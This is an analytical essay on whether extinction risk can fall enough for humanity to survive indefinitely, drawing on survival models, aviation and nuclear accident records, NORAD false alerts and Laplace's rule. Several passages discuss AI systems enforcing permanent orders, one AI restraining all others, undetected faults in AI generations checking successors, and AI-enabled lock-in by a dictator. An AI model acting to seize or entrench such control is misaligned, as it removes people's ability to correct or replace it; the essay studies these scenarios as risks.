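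The weakest assumption is that the first use of the weapon always succeeds. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos cites, ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills about half of humanity, and extinction takes 8,000 years on average. With the same figures, Sotos's formula, which treats every attack as fatal to civilisation, gives a median lifetime of about six hours. Cooper's survivors can rebuild their numbers, and a smaller population presumably also has fewer attackers. Sotos is explaining why nobody has heard from other civilisations, so a collapse that ends radio transmission counts as the end. The model deserves to be taken seriously as an argument about collapse, but it is a much weaker argument about extinction.

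Sotos also claims that a spread of values for P around the same average would make survival less likely. This is true if P varies from one capable person to another, though the effect is tiny unless someone is almost certain to attack. But if they all share the same unknown P, the spread makes survival more likely. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of surviving 7,000 years rises from 0.09% to 25%. Uncertainty about the height of a risk floor improves the odds in the same way.

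### Reasons to expect the dangers to end

According to a Slate Star Codex post, Ord imagines historians of the far future looking back on the twentieth and twenty-first centuries as one long Cuban missile crisis, after which life became much safer. An EA Forum entry on the time of perils quotes Carl Shulman, who gives seven reasons why he thinks it quite likely that the rate of extinction will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long.

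Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap and widespread detectors, barriers and sterilisation would protect them from pathogens. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, which could recover after a disruption. Colonies in space would survive local disasters. Aligned AI, which pursues the goals its makers intended, would stop misaligned AI and many other dangers. Advanced technology would also make policies stable; for example, AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

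Shulman's second reason conflicts with Sotos's argument about a million attacks. A vaccine protects against one disease, but a good air filter also removes viruses nobody has identified yet. If defences are general in this way, each new pathogen starts with a lower hazard than the last, as in the fourth row of the table, but if each attack needs its own remedy, the starting hazard doesn't fall. How general defences can be is partly an engineering question, and it seems possible to make progress on it without settling anything about the far future.

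General defences still have to cover almost every new danger. Suppose they completely stop nine out of ten and do nothing about the tenth. The total hazard then settles at 0.4% per century instead of 4%, and humanity lasts about 250 centuries on average instead of 25. This is a large improvement, but the risk keeps falling only if the share of new dangers that gets past the defences keeps shrinking.

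Most of Shulman's reasons concern particular kinds of disaster. Local production and space colonies also help against unfamiliar dangers, but they face the problem of shared causes described earlier. That leaves aligned AI and stable policies to deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The claim that the risk will approach zero, and not merely fall a long way, therefore depends mostly on them.

Dangerous inventions might also run out. Ord raises this possibility briefly, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, develops the underlying idea. MacAskill uses "technological maturity" for the point when society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. No new technology could then upset the existing order. Discoveries should slow even before that point, as fewer remain.

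This would make the sum finite, but it could still be large. If each danger adds 4% to the cumulative hazard, as in the model, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving ten more, a 14% chance of surviving fifty and a 2% chance of surviving a hundred. Biology might supply a very long list of dangers. Sotos notes that the influenza A virus has about 880 million variants that differ from it in two letters of its genetic code. Only a tiny fraction of these would behave differently enough to matter, but a finite list can still be too long to survive. Technological maturity also wouldn't remove existing weapons, and any without a full defence would remain a risk after the last discovery.

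The essay from Forethought assumes that artificial general intelligence is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would speed up research so much that society developed many of these technologies within years or decades. The effect on survival depends on whether people also solve the dangers faster. Suppose fifty dangers arrive almost at once. If it still takes a century to halve each one, the chance of long-run survival is 14%, the same as if they had arrived one at a time. If AI also makes people ten times faster at solving them, each danger carries only a 0.4% risk of extinction and the chance of survival rises to 82%. Vaccines and software patches might well come ten times faster, but a treaty between governments that distrust each other might not, unless AI changed how they negotiate and check on each other.

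### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord place some of their hope in humanity becoming wiser. Sagan wrote that many modern dangers arise "because we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". If people became wise enough to match their power, they might decline to make some inventions and handle the others with more care. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to grow into virtues such as prudence, patience and compassion. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so humanity could become more patient through better institutions even if the average person did not.

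David Thorstad complains in *High risk, low reward* that the argument lacks detail. Pessimists think risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will become wise enough to reduce it, and how soon. Thorstad accepts that prejudice may decline and that people may think more about the future, but he calls these moderate and familiar trends, much too weak to reduce risk as far as the argument requires.

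He tries to measure the effect of one of Ord's virtues, unity, which would make governments count the benefits of safety to people in other countries. He estimates that uniting the world would multiply the number of people a large country's government cares about by at most twenty. The true figure is about 24 for the United States and 6 for China, but the difference hardly affects the argument. He also mentions reforms to make governments more patient, such as citizens' assemblies and government commissioners that represent future generations. These may help, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they were.

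If twenty times as much concern cut the risk twentyfold, a risk of one in six per century would fall to about 0.8%, and humanity would last around 12,000 years on average. Reducing the risk to one in a million per century would take a factor of about 170,000. Thorstad's reply is therefore strong against anyone who expects ordinary moral progress alone to reduce the risk that much.

However, the factor of twenty limits how much more a united world would care, and the risk need not change in proportion. Ending an arms race could reduce the risk by far more than twentyfold without making anyone care more, or by much less if most of the danger comes from accidents or small groups.

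### A world government

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, make this reply to Thorstad. They use "world system of governance" to mean global institutions that settle disputes with recognised authority, make wars between states much less likely and help countries cooperate. It could be a world state or a much looser union of countries. It would reduce risk because governments without rivals to fear would have less reason to develop dangerous technology in secret or in a hurry. Jebari and Adler's examples include the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

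They argue that several schools of international relations predict such a system. Some realists think nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes almost impossible. The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks people's struggle for recognition as equals will make a world state inevitable, perhaps within about 200 years. If the risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, humanity would have a 69% chance of surviving those two centuries.

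The forecast is the weakest part of the argument. Jebari and Adler point to the growth of world trade, from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and to new bodies such as the International Criminal Court. But two world wars followed an earlier age of expanding trade, so half a century of growth is weak evidence for a permanent peace. The realist John Mearsheimer, whom they discuss, expects states to keep competing for power and to use international institutions for their own ends. Jebari and Adler also say it is difficult to predict how much a world system would reduce the risk, even if one did emerge. They conclude that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would be survivable, but they don't claim to have shown that humanity would last a billion years.

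Bostrom's more demanding remedy for a vulnerable world combines strong global governance with policing good enough to stop nearly anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom thinks that with both parts in place, people could safely continue inventing even if some inventions would otherwise destroy civilization. Existing institutions would handle most new dangers, so new technologies would bring less risk even if nobody had predicted their dangers.

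The policing would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each made one attempt per century with a weapon that could kill everyone, the police would have to stop all but about one in 800,000 attempts to keep the risk at 1% per century. In some cases the surveillance would also have to be in place before the invention, and so before any disaster that might persuade the public to accept it.

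Bostrom also warns that a despotic government could use the same system to crush every rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. His earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), discusses this more generally. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone accepts and enforces. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. If surveillance and similar technologies are good enough, a singleton might be stable forever.

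When one country is badly run today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples elsewhere. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom recommends reducing this danger by deliberately keeping many different societies inside the singleton, which a good one could do.

A singleton also conflicts with the idea of backing up humanity on other planets. By Bostrom's definition, a government on Earth isn't a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. A singleton can prevent arms races because nobody is outside its control. But settlements work as backups because they are separate, and if a singleton governed them all, a fatal mistake at the top could destroy every one. MacAskill mentions a possible solution in the Forethought essay. If star systems are much easier to defend than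 to attack, a balance of power between many independent groups might last indefinitely without a single ruler.

### Institutions that don't wear out

Human institutions change because their members die and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would remove this cause of change. They say it would become technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values or goals perfectly, and to run institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

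The preservation relies on machines being able to copy digital information exactly. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals and regularly compares them, replacing any part that differs from the other two. If a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each copy between checks, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^17. The probabilities of independent failures multiply here as they do for Eubanks's hard drives. This works better for data than for planets because the owner can replace a damaged file in seconds.

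MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AGI to enforce a constitution. It would train the AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then give it control of the police and the army. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places. Because working versions might gradually change as they learned, it could reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the American constitution. Rival countries could use a similar system to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the machines would do.

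Such a system might come about in stages. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a regime that can secure its power for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Despite the name, doubling the length of each stage is not enough to make the regime permanent. If every stage carries a 5% chance of failure, the regime's annual risk of falling declines roughly in inverse proportion to its age. It has about a 26% chance of lasting a billion years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure also halves from one stage to the next, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever. An institution meant to keep humanity safe indefinitely has to meet the same condition as humanity itself: its risk must fall fast enough to leave it a chance of lasting forever.

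Checking copies against the original also doesn't correct mistakes in the original. If the designers have misunderstood some danger, or trained the AGI towards a slightly wrong goal, a perfect preservation system preserves the mistake in every copy.

### A series of new systems

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, because it raises questions too large for the same paper. That argument often treats AI as one dangerous transition, after which an aligned system protects everybody. But AI arrives as a series of increasingly capable systems, and each may behave in ways its predecessors did not. A developer who has made one generation safe still has to make the next one safe, and the earlier methods may no longer work.

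Suppose a new generation of systems appears every year, and each carries a 0.5% risk of extinction when introduced. If nothing improves, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving a hundred generations. If developers learn enough from each generation to make the next one 10% less risky, the total risk across all future generations is only about 5%. If each generation is instead 10% riskier than the last, the chance of survival is about 43% after thirty generations and 10% after forty. The outcome depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become dangerous, which is the same question as for new and old technologies, but over years instead of centuries.

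Competition makes it harder for safety research to keep pace with new AI systems. In the 2026 model of an AGI race by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms may keep racing even though each expects the outcome to be bad for it. A firm in that position has little reason to delay a new system until its safety research has caught up. Earlier systems might do much of that research, which would help it keep up, but an undetected fault in one generation could then affect how well it checked the next.

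AI can end the perils only if successive AI systems eventually stop producing new risks. This could happen if developers agreed to stop building stronger systems, or if one system became reliable enough to supervise all of its successors and able to restrain everyone else's systems. The second would be a singleton, or something close to it. Whoever controlled that system during the transition might be able to decide the permanent order.

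MacAskill worries about who would hold absolute power, because people who seize it are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator with advanced technology might not need to terrorise anyone, because the regime could design new people or digital minds that approve of it. Even if the risk of extinction were low, this would be what Ord calls a "world in chains".

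A well-meaning order could also lock in a risk of extinction that is too high. Suppose its founders agree on a constitution that can't be amended and that allows some valuable but dangerous activity, with a true risk of 0.1% per century. This would be a large improvement on one in six, but the risk could never fall any further, and humanity would last about 100,000 years on average. To reduce the risk further, the order would have to let later generations change the rules as they learned more, and they could use the same freedom to make the rules worse.

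## Have accident rates fallen exponentially where they can be measured?

The arguments so far assume that people can keep cutting a danger by the same proportion every decade. Nobody can check this for extinction, but airlines and power companies have worked on safety for generations, and their accidents are on record. Flying is the best evidence that a steady proportional decline can last. Nuclear power supports this less clearly. A theory about software faults gives some idea of when to expect such a decline.

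### Flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published a study in 2024 of how many passengers die per boarding on commercial flights worldwide. Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, explains the measure with a thought experiment. Pick one boarding pass at random from all those that passengers used, and ask how likely it is that its owner did not survive the flight. MIT News' *Study*, a press summary of the 2024 paper, gives these figures:

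| Period | Deaths per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The last period is only five years long, so an improvement of 1.7 times is in line with the usual halving per decade. Over the whole record the risk fell by about 7% a year, with no sign of slowing. The data don't yet show the "irreducible risk level" that Barnett says people might expect. Likely reasons for the decline include collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators.

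The risk of dying on a passenger flight has fallen exponentially for at least half a century. If the decline continued forever, an immortal passenger who took ten flights a year would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever dying in a crash.

Newer figures also show a decline, but a slower one. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. That is a decline of about 5% a year, or a halving every 13 years. IATA counts accidents per flight rather than deaths per boarding, and the later figure is based on only about 31 fatal accidents, so chance could account for the slower pace. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, up from seven and 244 the year before. Two crashes caused more than three quarters of the 2025 deaths.

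The risk differs greatly between countries. In 2018–2022 it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups of countries in Barnett and Reig Torra's study. In the remaining countries it was about 1 in 2 million, roughly the worldwide average at the turn of the century. A passenger can choose a safer airline, but if a technology could kill everyone, people in careful countries would still be exposed to the mistakes of careless ones.

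The figures also leave out Covid-19. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimate that infections on planes led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, several times the roughly 1,000 passenger deaths from crashes and attacks that their rates imply for 2018–2022. Covid-19 was a new danger from outside aviation, and it arrived while the dangers that airlines had worked on for decades were still declining.

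### Nuclear power

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each, including evacuation, clean-up and $6 million for every death, and focused on those costing at least $20 million. The rate of these accidents per operating reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and has been roughly flat since. They estimate that the rate in 2015 was 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

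The median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the worst accidents became far more costly. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. In the distribution that Wheatley and colleagues fit to the later period, an accident costing at least ten times a given amount is more than a quarter as likely as one costing at least that amount.

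It is therefore doubtful whether fewer accidents meant less expected harm. If costs before 1980 followed an exponential distribution with the observed median, the average accident cost about $400 million. In the later period the average is about $1.5 billion, even if no accident can cost more than Fukushima did. Accidents per reactor would have had to fall by almost three quarters just to keep the expected damage the same, or by about nine tenths if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima. With no upper limit on costs, the average in their model is infinite.

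The change may not reflect a real shift in the risk of accidents. Wheatley and colleagues think it plausible that the industry reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979, which would lower the median without making reactors safer. Very large accidents may also have been possible all along, and the absence of one on the scale of Fukushima in the early years, when there were fewer reactors, may have been luck. Either way, the frequency of accidents is a poor guide to expected harm when a few very large ones cause most of the damage.

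Safety work that prevented nine out of ten moderate disasters would sharply reduce the overall rate of disasters, but it might barely change the chance of the most extreme ones, such as extinction.

The largest accidents may have a different mechanism from smaller ones. When Wheatley and colleagues ranked accidents by the radiation released, the top four (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym) formed a cluster well above the trend in the smaller ones. They suggest that beyond a certain point failures set off further failures and nobody can control the accident. There were only 15 accidents in the part of the scale they analysed, but if they are right, a good record of small accidents can't be extrapolated to the largest.

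### Why failure rates fall

A theory from 1996 shows how repairs alone can make a failure rate fall. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, consider a program with a hidden fault that strikes, on average, s times per year of use. As soon as it strikes, programmers find it and remove it. The probability that the fault is still there after T years of use is e^(−sT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

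s × e^(−sT)

A fault that strikes often has almost certainly come to light already, and one that strikes very rarely contributes little while it remains. The worst case is in between, at s = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T. For a program with N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

N/(eT)

The bound can be calculated without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. A program that starts with 100 faults will fail at most 3.7 times a year after ten years of use, and at most once every 27 years after a thousand years. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several real systems and found broad agreement. In one experiment on programs with 31 known faults, the time between failures was mostly longer than the theory's worst case. The one failure that came far earlier than that was caused by a fault that a repair had introduced.

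The bound falls as 1/T, which is the borderline case where the total hazard over all time is infinite. But it is a worst-case envelope, and no fixed set of faults can follow it forever. Each fault strikes once before somebody removes it, so N faults can cause only N failures in total. Here is what happens with three faults that strike on average once a year, once a decade and once a century:

| Years of use | Expected failures per year | Upper bound |
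|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0011 |

For the first hundred years, the failure rate falls about tenfold each time the period of use grows tenfold, because the more frequent faults disappear one after another. After that, only the rarest fault is likely to remain, and the rate falls exponentially by 1% a year. If the number of faults is finite, the failure rate always ends up falling exponentially, at a pace set by how often the rarest fault causes a failure. If that fault caused a failure once in a million years, the rate would take about 700,000 years to halve.

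A steady supply of new faults prevents the failure rate from falling exponentially. If upgrades add one new fault to a program every year, and each fault causes one failure before it is removed, the program will eventually fail about once a year, however common or rare the individual faults are. Google (2024) reports that security flaws in its Android phone software "decay exponentially", but also that the vast majority are in new or recently changed code. New technologies can keep the total risk of extinction up in the same way.

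Some failures don't come from repairable faults. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA note, describes a common pattern in which early defects disappear exponentially, leaving a constant failure rate.

The theory may also explain part of aviation's record. If hidden faults range from very common to very rare, the failure rate falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the total amount of experience. In an industry that grows exponentially, experience and the number of flights per year can both double every decade, for example. The risk per flight then halves every decade, and the number of crashes per year stays the same. If traffic stopped growing, each halving of the risk per flight would take twice as long as the last.

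Deliberate redesign has presumably made flying safer than this simple model implies, but the annual number of fatal accidents has fallen only slightly in recent years. IATA's figures show an average of seven a year over ten years and six a year over the latest five. Extinction risk per century corresponds to the number of crashes per year, not the risk per flight. Even if the risk of each dangerous activity falls exponentially, the total risk may not, because people may do more and more of it.

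### What the analogy needs

Most importantly, the theory only works if people survive the failures. The experiment found 31 faults because the programs could fail 31 times. If an unknown flaw caused extinction, nobody would be left to repair it. A flaw with a 1% chance per century of causing extinction will still have that chance in a thousand years, unless somebody finds it first. Testing and theory may find some of these flaws. But Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models can always miss errors, so they should not be enough to establish the reliability that jetliners demonstrably have. Airliners also have a record of decades of crashes and safe flights.

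Failures also have to be reported honestly. IATA found that only 63% of the investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 led to reports that met international obligations, and in Africa only 19% did. Wheatley and colleagues could find official severity scores for only about 40% of the nuclear power accidents in their database. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the severity scale, is responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear energy. Developers of dangerous weapons have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

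Repairs must also work most of the time. Bishop and Bloomfield show that an occasional faulty repair makes little difference in the long run, because later failures will reveal the new fault. If diagnosing each fault takes several failures, the bound on the failure rate is several times higher. Neither problem is serious for a word processor, but only because it can still be repaired after further failures.

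Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay much the same. In one of Bishop and Bloomfield's examples, telephone switches became less reliable again after long use, apparently because engineers were installing them at new sites where different faults came to light. Aviation still faces this problem. According to IATA, reported cases of false GPS signals were almost three times as common in 2025 as in 2023. Airlines can adapt because most such incidents don't end in a crash. A civilisation that keeps inventing things will change far more over centuries than a telephone switch does.

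### Can near misses take the place of failures?

People could learn from near misses and smaller disasters how to reduce the risk of extinction. Airlines learn from such events to some extent. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after accidents, including those of their competitors, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of significant danger. This is worrying because such incidents may have avoided disaster only by luck.

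The record of learning from smaller disasters is also mixed. The accident at Three Mile Island led to better simulators for training operators, new emergency instructions and risk models for individual plants. Moderate accidents became less costly afterwards, but the larger disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima still happened.

Nuclear weapons provide a better test of the reply, because a full-scale failure would be too destructive to be an acceptable way to learn. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that there were 2,200.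 One minute before he intended to call the president, he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had already taken off, the latter without Carter aboard.

The cause was a simulated attack that had got from a software test into the live warning system. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, NORAD then set up a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would have to test software on the live system again. GAO expected this to prevent that type of false alert.

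Less than seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a different fault caused another false alert. A failing 46-cent chip began writing the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, the same thing happened while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. This time NORAD changed its routine test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero, added software checks, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to other command posts. By 1985 it had dealt with the faults behind these alerts, but Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that "false events have not stopped".

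The sequence resembles Bishop and Bloomfield's model, in which engineers find and remove faults one by one. It shows that people can repair such a system without a nuclear war, but it doesn't show how many faults were left, and the records were poor. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data from its own computers before June 1980. Spokesmen guessed that the computers produced false data two or three times a year.

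The near misses also tested some safeguards much more than others. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess detections that might have been threats to North America. By the senators' count, four alerts in 1979 and 1980 went on to the next stage, which brings in more senior commanders. None reached the last stage, which would have involved the president. Officers therefore got plenty of experience sorting out strange signals, but the alerts never tested whether a president would retaliate against an attack that wasn't happening.

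Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had not brought the United States close to war, because people had judged the data correctly. Such reasoning can lead an organisation to treat a near miss as a success. After the 1979 alert, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who has studied these incidents, argues that the same error during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have ended worse. He thinks officials blamed chips and tapes to avoid admitting that the organisation was at fault.

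Other parts of the system were changing in the meantime. American plans from the late 1970s called for launching missiles while an attack was still under way. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argues that these plans weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. If better computers halved the number of false alarms but a hastier launch policy tripled the chance that each one led to war, the risk of accidental war would rise by half.

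## How could anyone tell that the risk is really falling?

Suppose humanity survives the next thousand years, and experts' estimates of the risk per century fall throughout. The risk itself may have fallen, or the experts may have learned from humanity's survival alone that the risk was never as high as they feared. In the second case, safety work did not cause the estimates to fall.

### Estimates that fall by themselves

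Pierre-Simon Laplace met this effect in the early nineteenth century, when he asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. He imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of white and black balls. Somebody draws a ball at random, looks at it and puts it back, so this urn, unlike Bostrom's urn of inventions, never changes. If every mixture is equally likely to begin with, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next one is black is

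1/(n + 2)

If each century is a draw from an urn and extinction is the black ball, the estimated risk is 50% in the first century, 8.3% after ten safe centuries and about 1% after a hundred, even though no black ball has been removed. Ord calls this an evidential gain in robustness, as opposed to a causal one, because only the observer's estimate has changed. The estimate also falls too slowly for long-run survival. It falls roughly as 1/n after n safe centuries, so the chance of surviving the first N centuries is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows.

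The rule is a crude way to estimate real risks. It puts the chance of the event in the first period at 50%, before anyone has observed anything, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that it therefore usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. Its estimate also depends on the length of a period. After one safe century, the rule puts the risk for the next century at 33%, but if the same century is counted as a hundred safe years, it puts the risk for the next hundred years at 50%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest a modification in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

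A more flexible model lets the hazard rate be any positive constant. It describes people's uncertainty about the constant with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and k. The average hazard is a/k at first. After t centuries of survival it is

a/(k + t)

With a = 1 and k = 5, the apparent hazard is 0.2 per century at the start, 0.067 after ten centuries and 0.0095 after a hundred. The chance of surviving t centuries is (k/(k + t))^a, which is 4.8% for a hundred centuries and 1 in 2 million for a billion years. This chance tends to zero because extinction is eventually certain at every hazard in the distribution. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) uses the same idea to explain why people in experiments discount future rewards as if the danger of losing them fell with time.

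The estimated hazard can fall while the true hazard grows. Ord considers a hazard that rises as a power of time, with its overall size unknown and possibly close to zero. If the hazard is proportional to time t, the estimate eventually falls as 2/t. Between the fiftieth century and the hundredth, the estimate would halve even though the true hazard had doubled. This result does not hold if the hazard grows exponentially.

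### A decline that looks exponential

Suppose people are 10% confident that the risk of extinction is already negligible, and 90% confident that it is 20% per century and always will be. Nobody does anything to reduce the risk, and the centuries pass safely.

| Safe centuries so far | Credence that the risk is negligible | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 51% | 9.8% |
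| 20 | 91% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 0.22% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 0.0026% |

Ten safe centuries raise the first credence from 10% to 51% and nearly halve the estimated risk. After twenty safe centuries, the estimate falls by almost a fifth every century, which is a fast exponential decline, even though the actual risk has not fallen.

If risk is a degree of belief, as Bostrom treats it, the survivors' risk really has gone down, and they are right to relax. But people at the start could have worked out the whole table in advance, and doing so would not have raised their chance of lasting forever. That chance was 10%, the credence they gave to the safe world. To raise it, someone would have had to lower the hazard in the dangerous world.

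Now suppose that half of the 90% goes to a third possibility, in which the hazard starts at the same level but halves every century. Humanity then has a 64% chance of lasting forever, so the overall chance rises to 10% + 45% × 64%, or about 39%. The long-run survival probability is always the sum, over all possible paths, of the credence in each path multiplied by the chance of surviving it. Paths with an infinite cumulative hazard add nothing to this sum, however the estimated risk changes in the meantime.

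A record of past safety does little to settle how much credence to give the paths on which total risk is finite. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* discusses how confident someone should be of a quadrillion more successes after seeing twelve out of twelve. Laplace's assumption that every success rate is equally likely gives a chance of about 1 in 77 trillion. If we instead reserve some probability for a success rate of exactly 100%, the same twelve observations give a substantial chance.

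A long record of survival is strong evidence against a high constant risk, but it does little to distinguish a danger that people removed from one that never existed. In the example with three possibilities, ten safe centuries are six times as likely if the hazard halves each century as if it stays at 20%, but only 1.6 times as likely if the risk was always negligible as if it halved. Survivors would end up assigning a 66% probability to the halving hazard, 23% to the negligible risk and 11% to the constant 20%.

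Researchers who test AI agents have faced the same problem. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take humans longer, and several analysts, including Ord, concluded from the shape of this decline that an agent's hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the shape of the curve can't show this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve, and so can tasks whose hazard rises. Zhao's remedy, which isn't possible for human history, is to run each task more than once. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, it will succeed twice in a row as often as it succeeds once. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the chance of two successes will be the square of the chance of one. How often the runs agree therefore shows how much the tasks differ, and with some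 further assumptions this bears on whether the hazard falls. In one set of runs from the evaluator METR, the results were evidence against a falling average hazard for all five of the leading models.

### What 200,000 years can show

Humanity has at least a long record of surviving natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this record to estimate how high the combined risk from those dangers could be. They compare the chance of surviving this long at a given constant extinction rate with the chance at a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, which is low enough to make survival almost certain. A higher rate is implausible if it makes survival far less likely than that.

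| Record | Annual risk that makes survival ten times less likely | Annual risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 per year, or about 0.7% per century. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, and perhaps below 1 in 870,000. Their method doesn't require a list of dangers, so the bound covers even natural disasters that scientists haven't thought of.

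Other evidence is consistent with this. The highest cited estimate for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years. If each eruption killed everybody, that rate would exceed the middle bound, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

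The bound limits only the average rate over the whole period, so it gives little evidence about trends. Both a risk that fell steadily for 200,000 years and one that rose would satisfy it.

It also applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors' survival in a world without nuclear weapons is no evidence about a world with them. At the weaker standard, the same calculation for the 81 years since 1945 rules out only risks above 1 in 35 per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. For a five-year-old technology, it rules out only risks above 37% per year.

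A longer record without a disaster lowers the bound on the hazard only slowly. At the weaker standard the bound is 2.3/t, so it halves each time the record doubles. Bringing it down to one in a million per century would take 230 million years without a disaster. If an estimate of the risk falls exponentially, then, something other than the record must be making it fall that fast. In the example with two possibilities, it was the assumption that the risk was either 20% or practically nothing.

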